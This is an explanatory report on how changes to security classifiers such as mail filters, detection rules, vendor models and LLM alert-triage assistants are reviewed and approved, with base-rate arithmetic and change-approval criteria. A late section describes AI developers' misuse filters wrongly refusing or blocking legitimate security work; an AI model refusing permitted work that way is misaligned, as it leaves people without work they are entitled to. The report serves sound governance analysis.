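# Human review of changes to automated security classifiers: who approves retraining and release, and how

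## Security classifiers, how they change and whom their errors affect

A security classifier is a program that labels or scores an item, such as an email, a file, a login or a web request, as malicious or harmless. Organisations use them because people cannot read everything that passes through a network. Axelsson estimated in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that even a small installation with a few tens of workstations could produce about a million log records a day.

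The most familiar security classifier is the email filter, which examines each incoming message and delivers it, moves it to a junk folder or holds it in quarantine, where the recipient may never look. A malware detector does much the same for files and programs on a computer. Bot detectors examine web requests. Cloudflare (2025), which relays traffic for many websites, runs a model that scores every request for signs that an automated program sent it, and the websites' owners decide what to do with the score. Employers can monitor staff accounts with anomaly detection, which Axelsson defined as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. It may detect the use of a stolen password or an employee's abuse of legitimate access, even if neither resembles a known attack, but it may also flag an accountant who works through the weekend before a tax deadline.

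In many of these systems, the model gives each item a score, and the system blocks the item or raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is lowered, the system catches more attacks but also more harmless items.

A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier treats as malicious. A false negative, or miss, is a malicious item that the classifier lets through. Three ratios describe how often these errors happen:

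- Recall is the share of malicious items that the classifier catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it treats as malicious.
- Precision is the share of the items it flags that really are malicious.

Published figures often cover only some of these. Microsoft (2026) compared its own email product with competing gateway filters. It counted a threat as missed if the filter did not detect it before delivery, and reported later removal from the inbox separately. The comparison gives misses per 1,000 users but no false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell whether the low number of misses came with more legitimate mail being wrongly flagged.

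No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error while attacks and ordinary business look alike, and people who write phishing mail (messages that trick the reader into giving up passwords or money) work hard to make it look ordinary. One sample in the September *VBSpam email security comparative review* by Răileanu and Luca (2026), a regular test of mail filters, was a German payment reminder that looked like a plain invoice notice. It came through Amazon's mail service from a sender that passed authentication, and had no attachment. Its link led to a page that collected signals from the visitor's browser before revealing its destination.

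### Why rare attacks make a small error rate costly

Suppose a mail filter handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 0.05%, or one legitimate message in 2,000. It catches 950 malicious messages and misses 50. It also blocks about 500 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Its precision is therefore

950 / (950 + 500) ≈ 66%

and about a third of what it blocks is ordinary mail.

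A rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but it applies to a group 999 times as large as the group of attacks. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and when *p* is tiny, *f* dominates the result. Raising the filter's recall from 95% to 99% improves its precision by only about one percentage point. Halving the false-positive rate takes precision to 79%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would block almost 10,000 legitimate messages a day and its precision would be about 9%. Precision can also collapse with no change in the filter at all: if attackers send 100 malicious messages a day instead of 1,000, it drops to 16%.

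Neglecting this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson calculated how severely it affects intrusion detection. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belonged to an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, gave a milder example in which a detector finds 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. With one attack for every hundred harmless items, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They recommended precision and recall for rare events, but warned that both mislead if the test data contain a higher proportion of attacks than real traffic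 does.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here. The filter's accuracy is 99.945%, but a program that delivered every message would reach 99.9%.

Independent tests are of limited help because they tend to reverse the usual proportions of harmful and legitimate items. In the June 2026 round of their test, Răileanu and Luca sent each product 97,781 spam messages and only 1,177 legitimate ones, not counting a few newsletters. Nine of the eleven products blocked none of the legitimate messages. But a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would block an average of 0.6 messages out of 1,177, and would have a slightly better than even chance of blocking none. A product with a perfect result could therefore still wrongly block 500 messages a day at an organization that receives a million legitimate ones. To rank the products, the testers subtracted five times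 the false-positive rate from the catch rate, but they stressed that customers differ in the balance they want.

Whether a false-positive rate is low therefore depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm each error does. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still doesn't clearly understand what "low" means, more than twenty years after Axelsson. A single number probably couldn't define it.

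### What can change

It is natural to speak of "the model" as the thing that changes. A decision to block, however, depends on at least seven things, and people can alter every one of them:

1. the training data and their labels, that is, the past examples and the verdicts attached to them;
2. the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
3. the input features, the traits of an item that the model takes into account;
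4. the threshold;
5. hand-written rules that run beside the model;
6. exceptions for particular senders, files or users;
7. the action that follows a given score or label.

Retraining covers the first two. The choice of examples matters even when the learning method stays the same, as Arp and colleagues showed with detectors of malicious Android apps. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store. With all the apps from Google's store, one detector's recall fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. With the mixed sources, the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Labels are another weak point, since reliable verdicts are often unavailable and the services researchers use instead do not always agree.

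The other five can change decisions without changing the weights. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed permissions on a database, and a query that built the bot model's list of features began to return duplicates, although nobody had retrained the model. The model normally used about 60 features, but the list grew past the software's limit of 200. On the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, requests failed. On the older version, every request received a bot score of zero, and websites with rules to block bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Sites on the older version that did not use the score in their rules were unaffected. The main failure lasted about three hours.

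Rules can cause errors even when no model is involved. Between 5 and 12 February 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft's service notice *EX1227432* (2026) gave the preliminary cause as an updated rule about web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. In an earlier incident, mentioned in Ubirata Online's *Exchange Online flags legitimate emails as phishing*, a machine-learning model wrongly marked mail from Gmail accounts as spam, though recipients could hardly have told whether a rule or a model was at fault in either case.

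Exceptions do the opposite and let items through. In September 2026, customers' own exceptions applied to 63% of emails that spoofed business services, according to Microsoft figures reported by Touil (2026) in *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks*. The messages had failed authentication, and a better model might not have stopped them if the exception took precedence.

Thresholds and actions are the easiest to change, often with a single setting. If a lower threshold raised the mail filter's false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.06% and caught ten more malicious messages a day, the filter would wrongly flag about ten more legitimate messages for each extra malicious one it caught. Cloudflare's *Email dispositions* lists five possible verdicts on a message and recommends a different treatment for each, such as blocking "malicious" mail and investigating "suspicious" mail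 internally. A customer who decides to block both changes what employees receive without changing any verdict.

Leaving all seven alone is also risky, because attacks and normal activity change over time in ways that make a trained classifier less accurate. This is called drift. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the ordinary causes of failure in machine learning, and in security, attackers also cause it deliberately and move quickly. One automated fraud campaign in the second quarter of 2026 reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Cloudflare refreshed its feature file every five minutes for similar reasons, so any approval step has to justify the delay it adds.

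### Who loses from each kind of error

A stakeholder is anyone who runs the classifier, depends on it, is subject to its monitoring or suffers from its errors. General schemes for machine learning separate some of these roles. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts a scheme by Tomsett and colleagues that distinguishes the people who act on a system's output, the people the decision is about and the people whose data trained the system. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add regulators and adversaries. Attackers have an interest in every change to a mail filter, but nobody owes them a say in it, and the definition above excludes them.

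| Stakeholder | Loss from a false positive | Loss from a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and investigates alerts | Time, and eventually trust in the alarms | An intrusion to investigate and repair |
| Managers of the organisation | Stopped work, late payments, lost orders | Fraud, stolen data, downtime |
| Email recipients and computer users | Mail that never arrives, programs that will not run | Stolen passwords or money, an infected machine |
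| Staff under monitoring | Suspicion, a locked account | An intruder who acts under their name |
| Outside senders, software makers and website visitors | Lost readers, customers or access | Fraud in their name |
| Customers and others whose data the organisation holds | Delayed service | Exposure of their data |
| The classifier's vendor | Complaints and emergency repairs | Loss of reputation and customers |

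These groups encounter the same filter's errors at different rates. A legitimate sender has a one in 2,000 chance of losing any given message, while an analyst who goes through the quarantine finds that one item in three is harmless. There is little evidence on how high the analyst's share of false alarms can get before analysts stop paying attention, and the threshold could be far below one in three or far above it. Axelsson found no experiments on the question in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

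When staff are monitored, the base rate of attackers matters for fairness. Very few employees are attackers, so a person flagged by even a good detector may be more likely innocent than guilty, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes of users in general. A manager who sees only the alarm is unlikely to know this.

Averages also hide how errors cluster. A faulty rule or a newly learned pattern hits the same senders day after day, whereas if the filter's 500 daily false positives fell at random, most senders would lose only an occasional message and send it again. In IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*, the co-founder of a small payments company said that a newsletter the company had bought, with some 50,000 subscribers, began landing in spam folders, sometimes with phishing warnings attached. The share of readers who opened it fell from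 around 80% to 10%, and the only remedy he knew of was a web form. AV-Comparatives (2026), a laboratory that tests antivirus products, partly accounts for clustering by grading each false alarm by the number of users it presumably affects.

Many of these losses go unnoticed by the people who could correct them. IBTimes UK wrote about the February incident at Microsoft in *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*, reporting that payment deadlines and contract windows may have passed and that most of those affected still did not know. The losses are conjecture, though reasonable. Victims of a successful fraud usually discover it when money is missing, but someone whose invoice was quarantined may assume the supplier hasn't sent it.

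### Reviewing alerts and reviewing changes

Human review of a classifier can mean reviewing its alerts or reviewing changes to it. An analyst who reviews an alert decides whether a single message or login was malicious, while someone who reviews a change decides how the system should treat every item from then on. Releasing one wrongly blocked message corrects one of the mail filter's 500 daily errors, but approving a change that doubles its false-positive rate adds another 500 every day.

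Reviewing an alert and changing the system can happen on the same screen. When the filter has flagged a legitimate email, Cloudflare's *Troubleshoot Email security* tells administrators to submit the message for reclassification and then add the sender to a list of acceptable senders to prevent future blocks. The first step is alert review, but the second changes the system and may later help an attacker who takes over that sender's account. This report covers the review of changes, so verdicts on single alerts matter here mainly when they become labels for retraining.

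"Stakeholder-in-the-loop" is a loose phrase for involvement of this kind. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes governing language models through public comment periods for low-risk uses, citizen panels and workshops for medium-risk ones, and binding joint decisions with veto rights for high-risk ones. A company could call any of these "involving stakeholders". Here the phrase means, more narrowly, that stakeholders see a proposed change to a security classifier, with evidence of its likely effects, and can influence whether it goes live, in what form, or whether it stays. Their powers may range from advice to a veto. A feedback form does not qualify if nobody who can stop or reverse a change reads it. Working a shift clearing alerts does not qualify either.

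## How security teams and vendors review changes today

People can review a change to a security classifier only if they have access to the part that changes. A company that writes its own detection rules can have a second person review every edit. If it uses a vendor's mail filter, the vendor's staff handle retraining, and the company may not notice a new model until mail goes missing. Language models have also introduced assistants that help a SOC investigate alerts, and filters that AI developers use to try to stop their models from helping attackers.

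| Setting | Who can make a change | Who can stop it beforehand | What other stakeholders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rules written in-house | Analysts and engineers in the SOC | A colleague or manager, if the team requires approval | Complain about alerts, ask for an exception |
| Models run by a vendor | The vendor | The vendor's own staff | Adjust the settings open to customers, report errors |
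| Language-model assistants in a SOC | The SOC, for the instructions and the choice of model; the developer, for the model itself | The SOC, for the parts it controls | Reject the assistant's answers |
| AI developers' misuse filters | The developer | The developer's own staff | Rephrase a request, or appeal if the developer accepts appeals |

These are powers, and people who have them need not use them.

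### Detection rules written in-house

A detection rule is a hand-written test that a computer applies to an organisation's logs. It might raise an alert when one account logs in from London and Sydney within an hour. Such rules usually run in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from many machines. SANS (2025), a training institute for security staff, surveyed 264 practitioners and found that the leading source of detections was custom development (42%), followed by vendors (37%) and open source (17%).

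Engineers adjust, or tune, a rule when it produces too many false positives. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, report the case of a SOC whose language model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large, encrypted and sent at an odd hour. A hand-written rule for such transfers would make the same mistake, and an engineer could correct it in several ways. The broadest exception ignores all transfers between midnight and four in the morning, including an intruder's. An exception for the backup server is narrower, but it also covers an intruder who takes over that server. An exception for traffic from the backup server to the backup provider's address is narrower still, though it stops working when the provider changes its address. All three stop the same false alarms on the first night, so a colleague reviewing the change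 has to read the exception itself to tell them apart, because the alert queue would look the same.

Some teams make that reading routine by managing detections as code, which means keeping their rules as text files in a shared repository, as programmers do with software. The engineer in this example would propose the exception as an edit to a file. Automated tests would then apply the edited rule to stored logs, ideally including an ordinary night of backups and a simulated theft. A colleague would read the edit and, if they approved it, the engineer would merge it into the main copy, from which the SIEM takes its rules. If the rule later missed a theft, the team could look up who had changed it and restore the earlier version. Splunk's *Codify to Fortify* recommends the method for its record of who changed what, its automated checks and the ease of undoing a change. But Splunk sells a SIEM,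 and its advice doesn't show what most teams do.

The closest thing to a measurement of these practices is *The State of Detection Engineering 2026* (Williams, 2026), a survey of 307 practitioners for SANS. *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026* (Anvilogic, 2026), the sponsor's summary of the survey, reports that 62% keep their rules under version control, 58% have peer review, and 42% have connected their rules to a pipeline that tests and installs changes automatically. The 58% probably overstates how much review happens, because it counts practitioners who have peer review, not changes that go through it. A team that reviews new rules but lets analysts add exceptions on their own could truthfully report having peer review. The figures also don't show whether the pipelines run every rule against simulated attacks or only check for typing errors.

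Respondents mostly blamed the slow spread of these methods on a lack of time (72%) and of in-house skills (61%). Anvilogic sells software to make up for these shortages, so it has a reason to exaggerate them. It also reported that 59% of teams track their false-positive rates but only 14% make reducing them a priority, which is harder to explain by a lack of skills.

Neither survey's published findings show who does the tuning, but job descriptions from one company give a partial answer. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a firm that monitors other organisations' networks for attacks. The 24 first-line analysts' duties included sorting incoming alerts and tuning false positives. The seven senior analysts were responsible for improving the SIEM's rules. Second-line analysts reviewed their junior colleagues' work, but the list of duties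 doesn't include approving rule changes. The analysts were volunteers, and other firms may divide the work differently.

People outside the SOC seem to have less contact with the process. In SANS's 2025 survey, 58% of organisations had integrated detection engineering with the team that responds to incidents, but only 35% had integrated it with application teams and 31% with infrastructure teams. In the backup example, the infrastructure team knows when the backups run and where they go, and would be the first to hear of a coming change to the provider's address. SANS published no findings about the employees whose accounts the rules monitor.

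Some changes never go through a repository. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts cope with a steady stream of worthless alerts, partly by writing blanket suppression rules that hide whole groups of them. An analyst may see such a rule as a way to get through the shift, but it changes how every later alert in the group is handled and hides the alerts that would have revealed a mistake in the rule.

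One SOC analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a playbook, the written procedure for responding to a type of incident, becomes official only after at least two people have agreed to it. The same interviews suggest that people who review detection rules may soon have more to read. One engineer had used a language model to write rules and found that it lacked information about the products concerned and mixed things up. According to Anvilogic's summary, 83% of practitioners use AI tools, but only 42% trust them with core work such as tuning.

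### Models run by a vendor

When a vendor runs the model, customers mainly control how to act on its verdicts. During Cloudflare's failure in November 2025, some websites avoided the wrongful blocking because their rules ignored the bot score. But those websites weren't relying on the product, and ignoring its score is not really a way to review changes to it.

Customers had no proposal to read before that failure or before Microsoft's quarantine of legitimate mail in February 2026, so they could act only afterwards. They can submit a wrongly flagged email for reclassification, which may correct that one verdict, and the vendor may use the message in retraining, but customers get no vote on the next model. Voting on every version would be impractical for something that changes as often as Cloudflare's feature file.

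It is unclear how many vendors announce model changes in advance. The published SANS survey findings cover errors in vendors' detections and whether customers tailor the tools, but not advance notice.

Many customers take what the vendor supplies. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 practitioners about their SOCs, including their use of AI and machine learning. The most common approach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, was to use vendors' tools without customisation (38%), while 31% customised existing tools and 20% built their own. A SOC that customises a tool can review its own changes, but the vendor may still replace the underlying model. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that addressing bias in language models was "really not up to us" because the provider controlled the training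 data.

Dissatisfaction with vendors' detections is widespread. According to SANS's account of its 2025 survey, 64% of respondents cited high false-positive rates in vendors' tools as a problem. Anvilogic interprets the figure differently, stating that 66% of false positives come from rules supplied by vendors, up from 64% in 2025. If the survey question stayed the same, the 66% is probably the share of practitioners who complain about vendors' false positives, not the share of false positives that vendors cause.

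Complaints of this kind are older than the current language models. *99% False Positives* (2022), by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, is a qualitative study of security alarms with 21 practitioners from several organisations. Mink and colleagues (2023) studied the views of 18 practitioners on machine-learning tools. Thurner and colleagues cite both among studies that found low adoption of such tools because practitioners doubted their reliability. They also cite Alahmadi's study for the objection that SOCs could not test the models adequately for high-security environments. This objection also applies to changes, since a customer who can't test the current model can't compare it with a candidate replacement.

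Part of the difficulty is that real attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If that SOC ran 100,000 past alerts through a candidate model, it would have about ten attack-related alerts to judge the model by.

Thurner and colleagues mention work by Kokulu and others in which practitioners complained more about differences within the organisation than about false alarms. Managers concentrated on metrics, while analysts cared about usability and the constraints of daily work. A manager and an analyst reviewing the same change could therefore disagree even with the same evidence.

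### Language-model assistants that investigate alerts

A language-model assistant acts as a security classifier when it labels an alert as malicious or benign. A SOC can change this classifier without retraining a model by switching to another model, giving the assistant access to different data, or editing the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives in ordinary language.

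Many organisations have no settled process in which such a change could come up for approval. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. If both percentages refer to all respondents, more than half of those using the tools had not built them into one. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so those for language models alone could be higher or lower.

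Analysts in the eSentire study used a language model comparatively cautiously. Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 questions that the 45 analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts used an internal gateway, and the model had no access to the internet or to the SOC's systems. About 31% of the questions were about commands, often what a command did, while 22% were requests to write or edit text and 11% were about code. The analysts mostly made the decisions themselves, and *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by the Australian science agency CSIRO, cites the research as evidence that they preferred context to recommendations. When a model is used this way, changing it alters the explanations analysts receive, but they still decide what to do about each alert. A misleading explanation can still lead to a wrong decision, and the researchers did not measure the accuracy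 of the answers. One analyst submitted about 600 of the questions, and the model is now several generations old.

For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 security operations practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Most preferred assistance to automation, which the researchers describe as consistent with earlier research. But the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said it already used a language model to help handle "impossible traveler" alerts, which flag logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time.

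In the interviews, participants said more about checking a model's answers than about checking changes to the model. They described experienced colleagues who compared the output with other evidence by hand. They also said they always used up-to-date models and kept track of which performed best. For a SOC that relies on a model's verdicts, each upgrade changes a security classifier, but participants described these upgrades as routine. Some suggested automated validation pipelines, which Thurner and colleagues recorded as an idea rather than an existing practice.

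A majority of the participants also wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. This is a choice about the threshold, even if the SOC makes it by editing a prompt. The extra alerts have to be reviewed by the analysts whose workload the assistant was supposed to reduce. Managers asked who controlled the use of language models in their SOCs.

Thurner and colleagues recruited only people who had used language models, most of them in western Europe, and relied on what they said. There is some reason to discount what participants said about safeguards in particular. Almost all of them brought up retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults an organisation's own documents before answering, as a protection against errors, but only one mentioned using it. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), who analysed Reddit discussions in *Like a Hammer,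 It Can Build, It Can Break*, also note that little evidence exists about how these tools are actually used, even as vendors advertise autonomous ones.

#### An assistant that analysts could change themselves

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes in much more detail how an assistant changes in use. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for about fourteen months and built an assistant called the Companion. It read a ticket (the record of an alert and its investigation), searched logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report. It could not close a ticket or alter any of the SOC's systems. During the last four months, the researchers offered it to other analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced enough. They then compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts.

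The analysts used at least some of the draft text on 98 tickets (91%), but they agreed with the Companion's verdict on only 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they removed the recommended action and filed the report without one. The researchers found no case in which an analyst added an action or made one more severe. The verdicts directly contradicted each other on seven tickets, and each time the Companion had called the activity malicious and the analyst called it benign. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the Companion and the rest matters of judgement. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the figures can't establish whether the analysts or the Companion were right.

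Some of the disagreements pointed to a change that the SOC could have made. The Companion gave an uncertain verdict on 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same detection signature, which looked for a kind of Cloudflare tunnel. These tunnels make a private computer reachable from the internet, and the analysts knew that students at the university often set them up. They applied this knowledge to each ticket separately, when one line in the Companion's instructions might have covered all fifteen. It would have been worth having a second person review that line, because an intruder can set up a tunnel too.

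Analysts could write such a line without asking anyone. Each could save several versions of the system prompt to choose from, and could pick one of three language models for each investigation. The prompts set the Companion's style, the order in which it consulted its sources, and when it gave up a line of inquiry. Some analysts habitually skipped further checks on outside addresses once the traffic looked like a routine software update. A prompt that reproduced this habit would save time, but it would also make the Companion easier to deceive with traffic that imitated an update.

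The managers could not easily review these edits. They had chosen who could use the Companion, but only the research team could see its logs, which included the prompt versions. This restriction protected the analysts in the study, but it would be odd in a permanent system. Management had also not officially approved the Companion. Even so, analysts used it for 47.9% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks of the recorded period, and one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

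Banstola and colleagues present the freedom to edit prompts as a success. They scored how closely each final report matched the draft, and even reports that analysts had written from scratch typically scored around 50%. The median was 69.8% for the 38 tickets that used the original default prompt and 98.2% for the 55 that used prompts analysts had written themselves. But a revised default prompt, in which the researchers changed only the layout of the report, had a median of 94.2% on 15 tickets. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from laying out drafts the way analysts wanted. The comparison was also uncontrolled, since analysts chose their own tickets and prompts and the system changed during the study. A high score is good evidence that a prompt suits its author, but it can't show that the Companion catches more attacks, which an approver would need to know.

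Analysts had been reluctant to rely on the Companion's written account of what a database contained, even when it was correct. On 28 May 2026, the researchers changed the Companion for the whole group so that it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and they saw a marked rise in analysts' willingness to use it. Only three tickets predated the change, too few for a numerical comparison. Still, the analysts had a sensible reason to trust the screenshots more, because the Companion's language model could invent a written account of a lookup but could not produce the screenshot itself.

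Detailed observation of this kind is rare. Ndichu and colleagues narrowed 1,842 records published between 2015 and 2026 to 87 core studies of systems that filter, rank, connect or explain alerts. They graded each study by the setting of its evidence, with tests in working SOCs at the top and synthetic data or no measurements at the bottom. Only a small subset reached the top grade, and within it they separated peer-reviewed trials with analysts from evidence supplied by vendors or preprints. They placed *LLMs in the SOC* in the second group. Most of this literature therefore offers little evidence of how a SOC reviews a new version of a system, because a system that has only run on a benchmark has no users who could object to the change.

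### AI developers' filters against cyber misuse

AI developers also screen requests to their models for signs that a user is preparing an attack. These filters are security classifiers too, and a false positive means a refusal or a blocked account for someone doing legitimate security work.

Such errors are hard to avoid because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. The eSentire analysts asked what suspicious commands did and how scripts worked. One participant in Thurner and colleagues' study, whose job was to attack the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, had used a language model to write a script that put a network device under heavy load. A filter could hardly tell from the request alone that this was not preparation for an attack. Nineteen of the 25 participants used commercial cloud models in their SOCs, so a model developer could interrupt their work by lowering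 its filter's threshold, even if they had changed nothing themselves.

The field studies don't estimate how often wrongful refusals happen. Thurner and colleagues did not include them among the five risks they asked participants to assess. Singh and colleagues excluded 32 of the original 3,122 questions because the model gave no meaningful answer, for example when input was missing or the task was unsupported, but they didn't count refusals separately. The studies also don't establish who at a developer approves a new threshold, whether outside security researchers see a proposed filter before release, or how many appeals from wrongly flagged researchers succeed. An appeal can restore one researcher's access without changing the filter, just as one email can be reclassified without changing the email filter.

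## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

Cloudflare rebuilt the feature file for its bot model every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a reviewer had spent ten minutes on each file, the reviews would have taken 48 hours of work a day, so two people would have had to be on duty at all times. By the time a reviewer approved a file, two newer ones would have been ready.

A weekly retrain leaves far more time for review, but even then the wait has a price. A rough comparison shows when it is worth paying. Let *q* be the probability that a change is faulty and the reviewer stops it, *H* the harm the fault would otherwise do before someone reversed it, *d* the delay in hours and *c* the harm from each hour of delay. Review before release pays if

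*qH* > *dc*

Suppose that, for the mail filter that handles 1,000,000 messages a day, delaying a retrain by a day lets through ten more malicious messages. Suppose also that a faulty retrain would double the false-positive rate for three days and block 1,500 extra legitimate messages. If a wrongly blocked message and a missed attack count as equally harmful, although a missed attack is usually worse, review reduces total harm when it stops more than one faulty retrain in every 150 reviewed.

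An urgent rule is a harder case. A phishing campaign is getting 600 messages an hour past the filter, and an analyst has written a rule to block it. Waiting two hours for approval would let in 1,200 phishing messages. If the worst the rule could do is double the false-positive rate for three hours, it would block about 60 extra legitimate messages, so even a perfect reviewer could not prevent enough harm to justify the wait. But if a mistake could make the rule match all mail, it would block about 125,000 legitimate messages in three hours, and a 1% chance that review would prevent this would justify the delay.

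An urgent rule is safe to release quickly only if something limits the damage it can do. A program could suspend any new rule that catches more than 2,000 messages in an hour. A faulty rule would then catch about 2,000 legitimate messages before the program suspended it, and advance review would be worthwhile only if reviewers stopped an error this serious in at least 60% of urgent rules.

### Four ways to treat a change

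An organisation can handle a proposed change in one of four ways:

- A person other than the proposer approves the change before release. Some organisations give this job to a change advisory board, a group outside the proposing team that meets to assess changes.
- The change goes live without individual approval because it falls within a pre-approved range, a set of limits that people agreed in advance and a program checks.
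- Someone with emergency powers releases the change at once, and a reviewer examines it afterwards.
- Nobody releases it.

A pre-approved range for the weekly retrain might cover any candidate model that uses the same features and the same kinds of training data as the current one. On recent mail, the candidate would need a false-positive rate of at most 0.055% and recall of at least 94%. If it passed, the program would release it and record the results. If it failed, the program would keep the current model and alert a person. The approvers would make one decision instead of 52 a year, but a carelessly set limit can do harm with every weekly release.

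The limits should apply to changes from a fixed version of the model as well as from the latest one. If each weekly retrain may raise the false-positive rate by 5% of its previous value, a year of retrains that all pass can raise it from 0.05% to 0.63%. The filter would then block about 6,300 legitimate messages a day instead of 500.

### Criteria for choosing

The first thing to consider about a change is its reach, meaning how many items and people it could affect before anyone noticed a fault. A setting that a vendor copies to every customer has far more reach than an exception for one mailbox.

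Undoing a change doesn't always undo its harm. An administrator can restore an old threshold in a minute and release the quarantined messages, but a supplier whose bid stayed in quarantine past the deadline has still lost the contract. It also matters whether the system blocks items or only raises alerts. A faulty alerting rule mostly wastes analysts' time, which they will complain about. A rule that suppresses alerts also blocks nothing, but its faults may go unnoticed for months because they produce no complaints.

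Approvers also need to know who the errors harm and whether the change shifts that harm from one group to another. Engineers who have to clear the alerts from their own rule have a good reason to fix it, but much less reason to notice when it harms outside senders.

Finally, a change may be of a new kind, such as the first use of a new data source, and so have no track record. Past retrains give some idea of how often retrains go wrong, although 50 in a row without trouble are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

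A points system would be a poor way to combine these criteria, since four reassuring answers could outweigh one alarming one. It seems better to require a person's approval whenever a change could do lasting harm, shift errors onto another group or introduce something new. Wide reach alone need not require it if the automatic checks are good. Urgency can justify releasing first and reviewing later, provided there is a cap on the damage. On this approach, six changes to the mail filter would go as follows:

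| Change | Reach and effect | Can people undo the harm? | Who bears the errors | New in kind? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly retrain with the same features and kinds of data | All mail; blocks | Mostly, by releasing mail from quarantine | The same groups as before | No | Pre-approved range |
| Lower threshold for quarantine | All mail; blocks | Mostly, by releasing mail from quarantine | More senders and recipients of legitimate mail | No | Individual approval |
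| New data source about staff, such as resignation notices | All staff; alerts | No, once managers have acted on it | Staff | Yes | Individual approval before collection starts |
| Urgent rule against a live phishing campaign | Mail that matches; blocks | Mostly, if someone checks the quarantine soon | Senders of similar legitimate mail | Partly | Emergency release with a cap, then review |
| Rejecting suspicious mail instead of quarantining it | All suspicious mail; blocks | No, if the filter keeps no copy | Senders and recipients | Yes | Individual approval |
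| Exception for all mail from a large mailing service | All mail from that service; lets it through | No, once someone has paid a fraudster | Recipients and their employer | Partly | No release; propose a narrower exception |

Lowering the threshold means changing only one setting, so a team could easily come to treat it as routine. A test can measure the tradeoff, which in the earlier example was about ten more legitimate messages blocked for each extra attack caught, but it can't determine whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. Approvers could decide that once, then pre-approve a small range around the agreed threshold for later changes.

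The new data source raises a different problem, which test results would not show. Suppose the filter also checks outgoing mail for stolen documents, and that it becomes more accurate when it has data on who has resigned. The candidate could pass every limit on recall and false positives, but the employer would be watching people more closely because they had decided to leave. Whether a person must approve a change therefore has to depend on what the change alters, and this has to be decided before anyone looks at the test results.

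People who want a change released quickly have an incentive to describe it as routine. A program can make this harder by comparing the candidate's features, data sources and actions with those of the current classifier and alerting an approver if any differ. People can also get around the rules by splitting a large change into small ones. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version helps to expose this.

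### Approval in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed a much more detailed form of pre-approved range. It authorises medical devices, including software that uses machine learning, and manufacturers generally need a new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022 (*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code), a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan the agency has already approved.

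The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain, and the 2025 edition keeps the same three.

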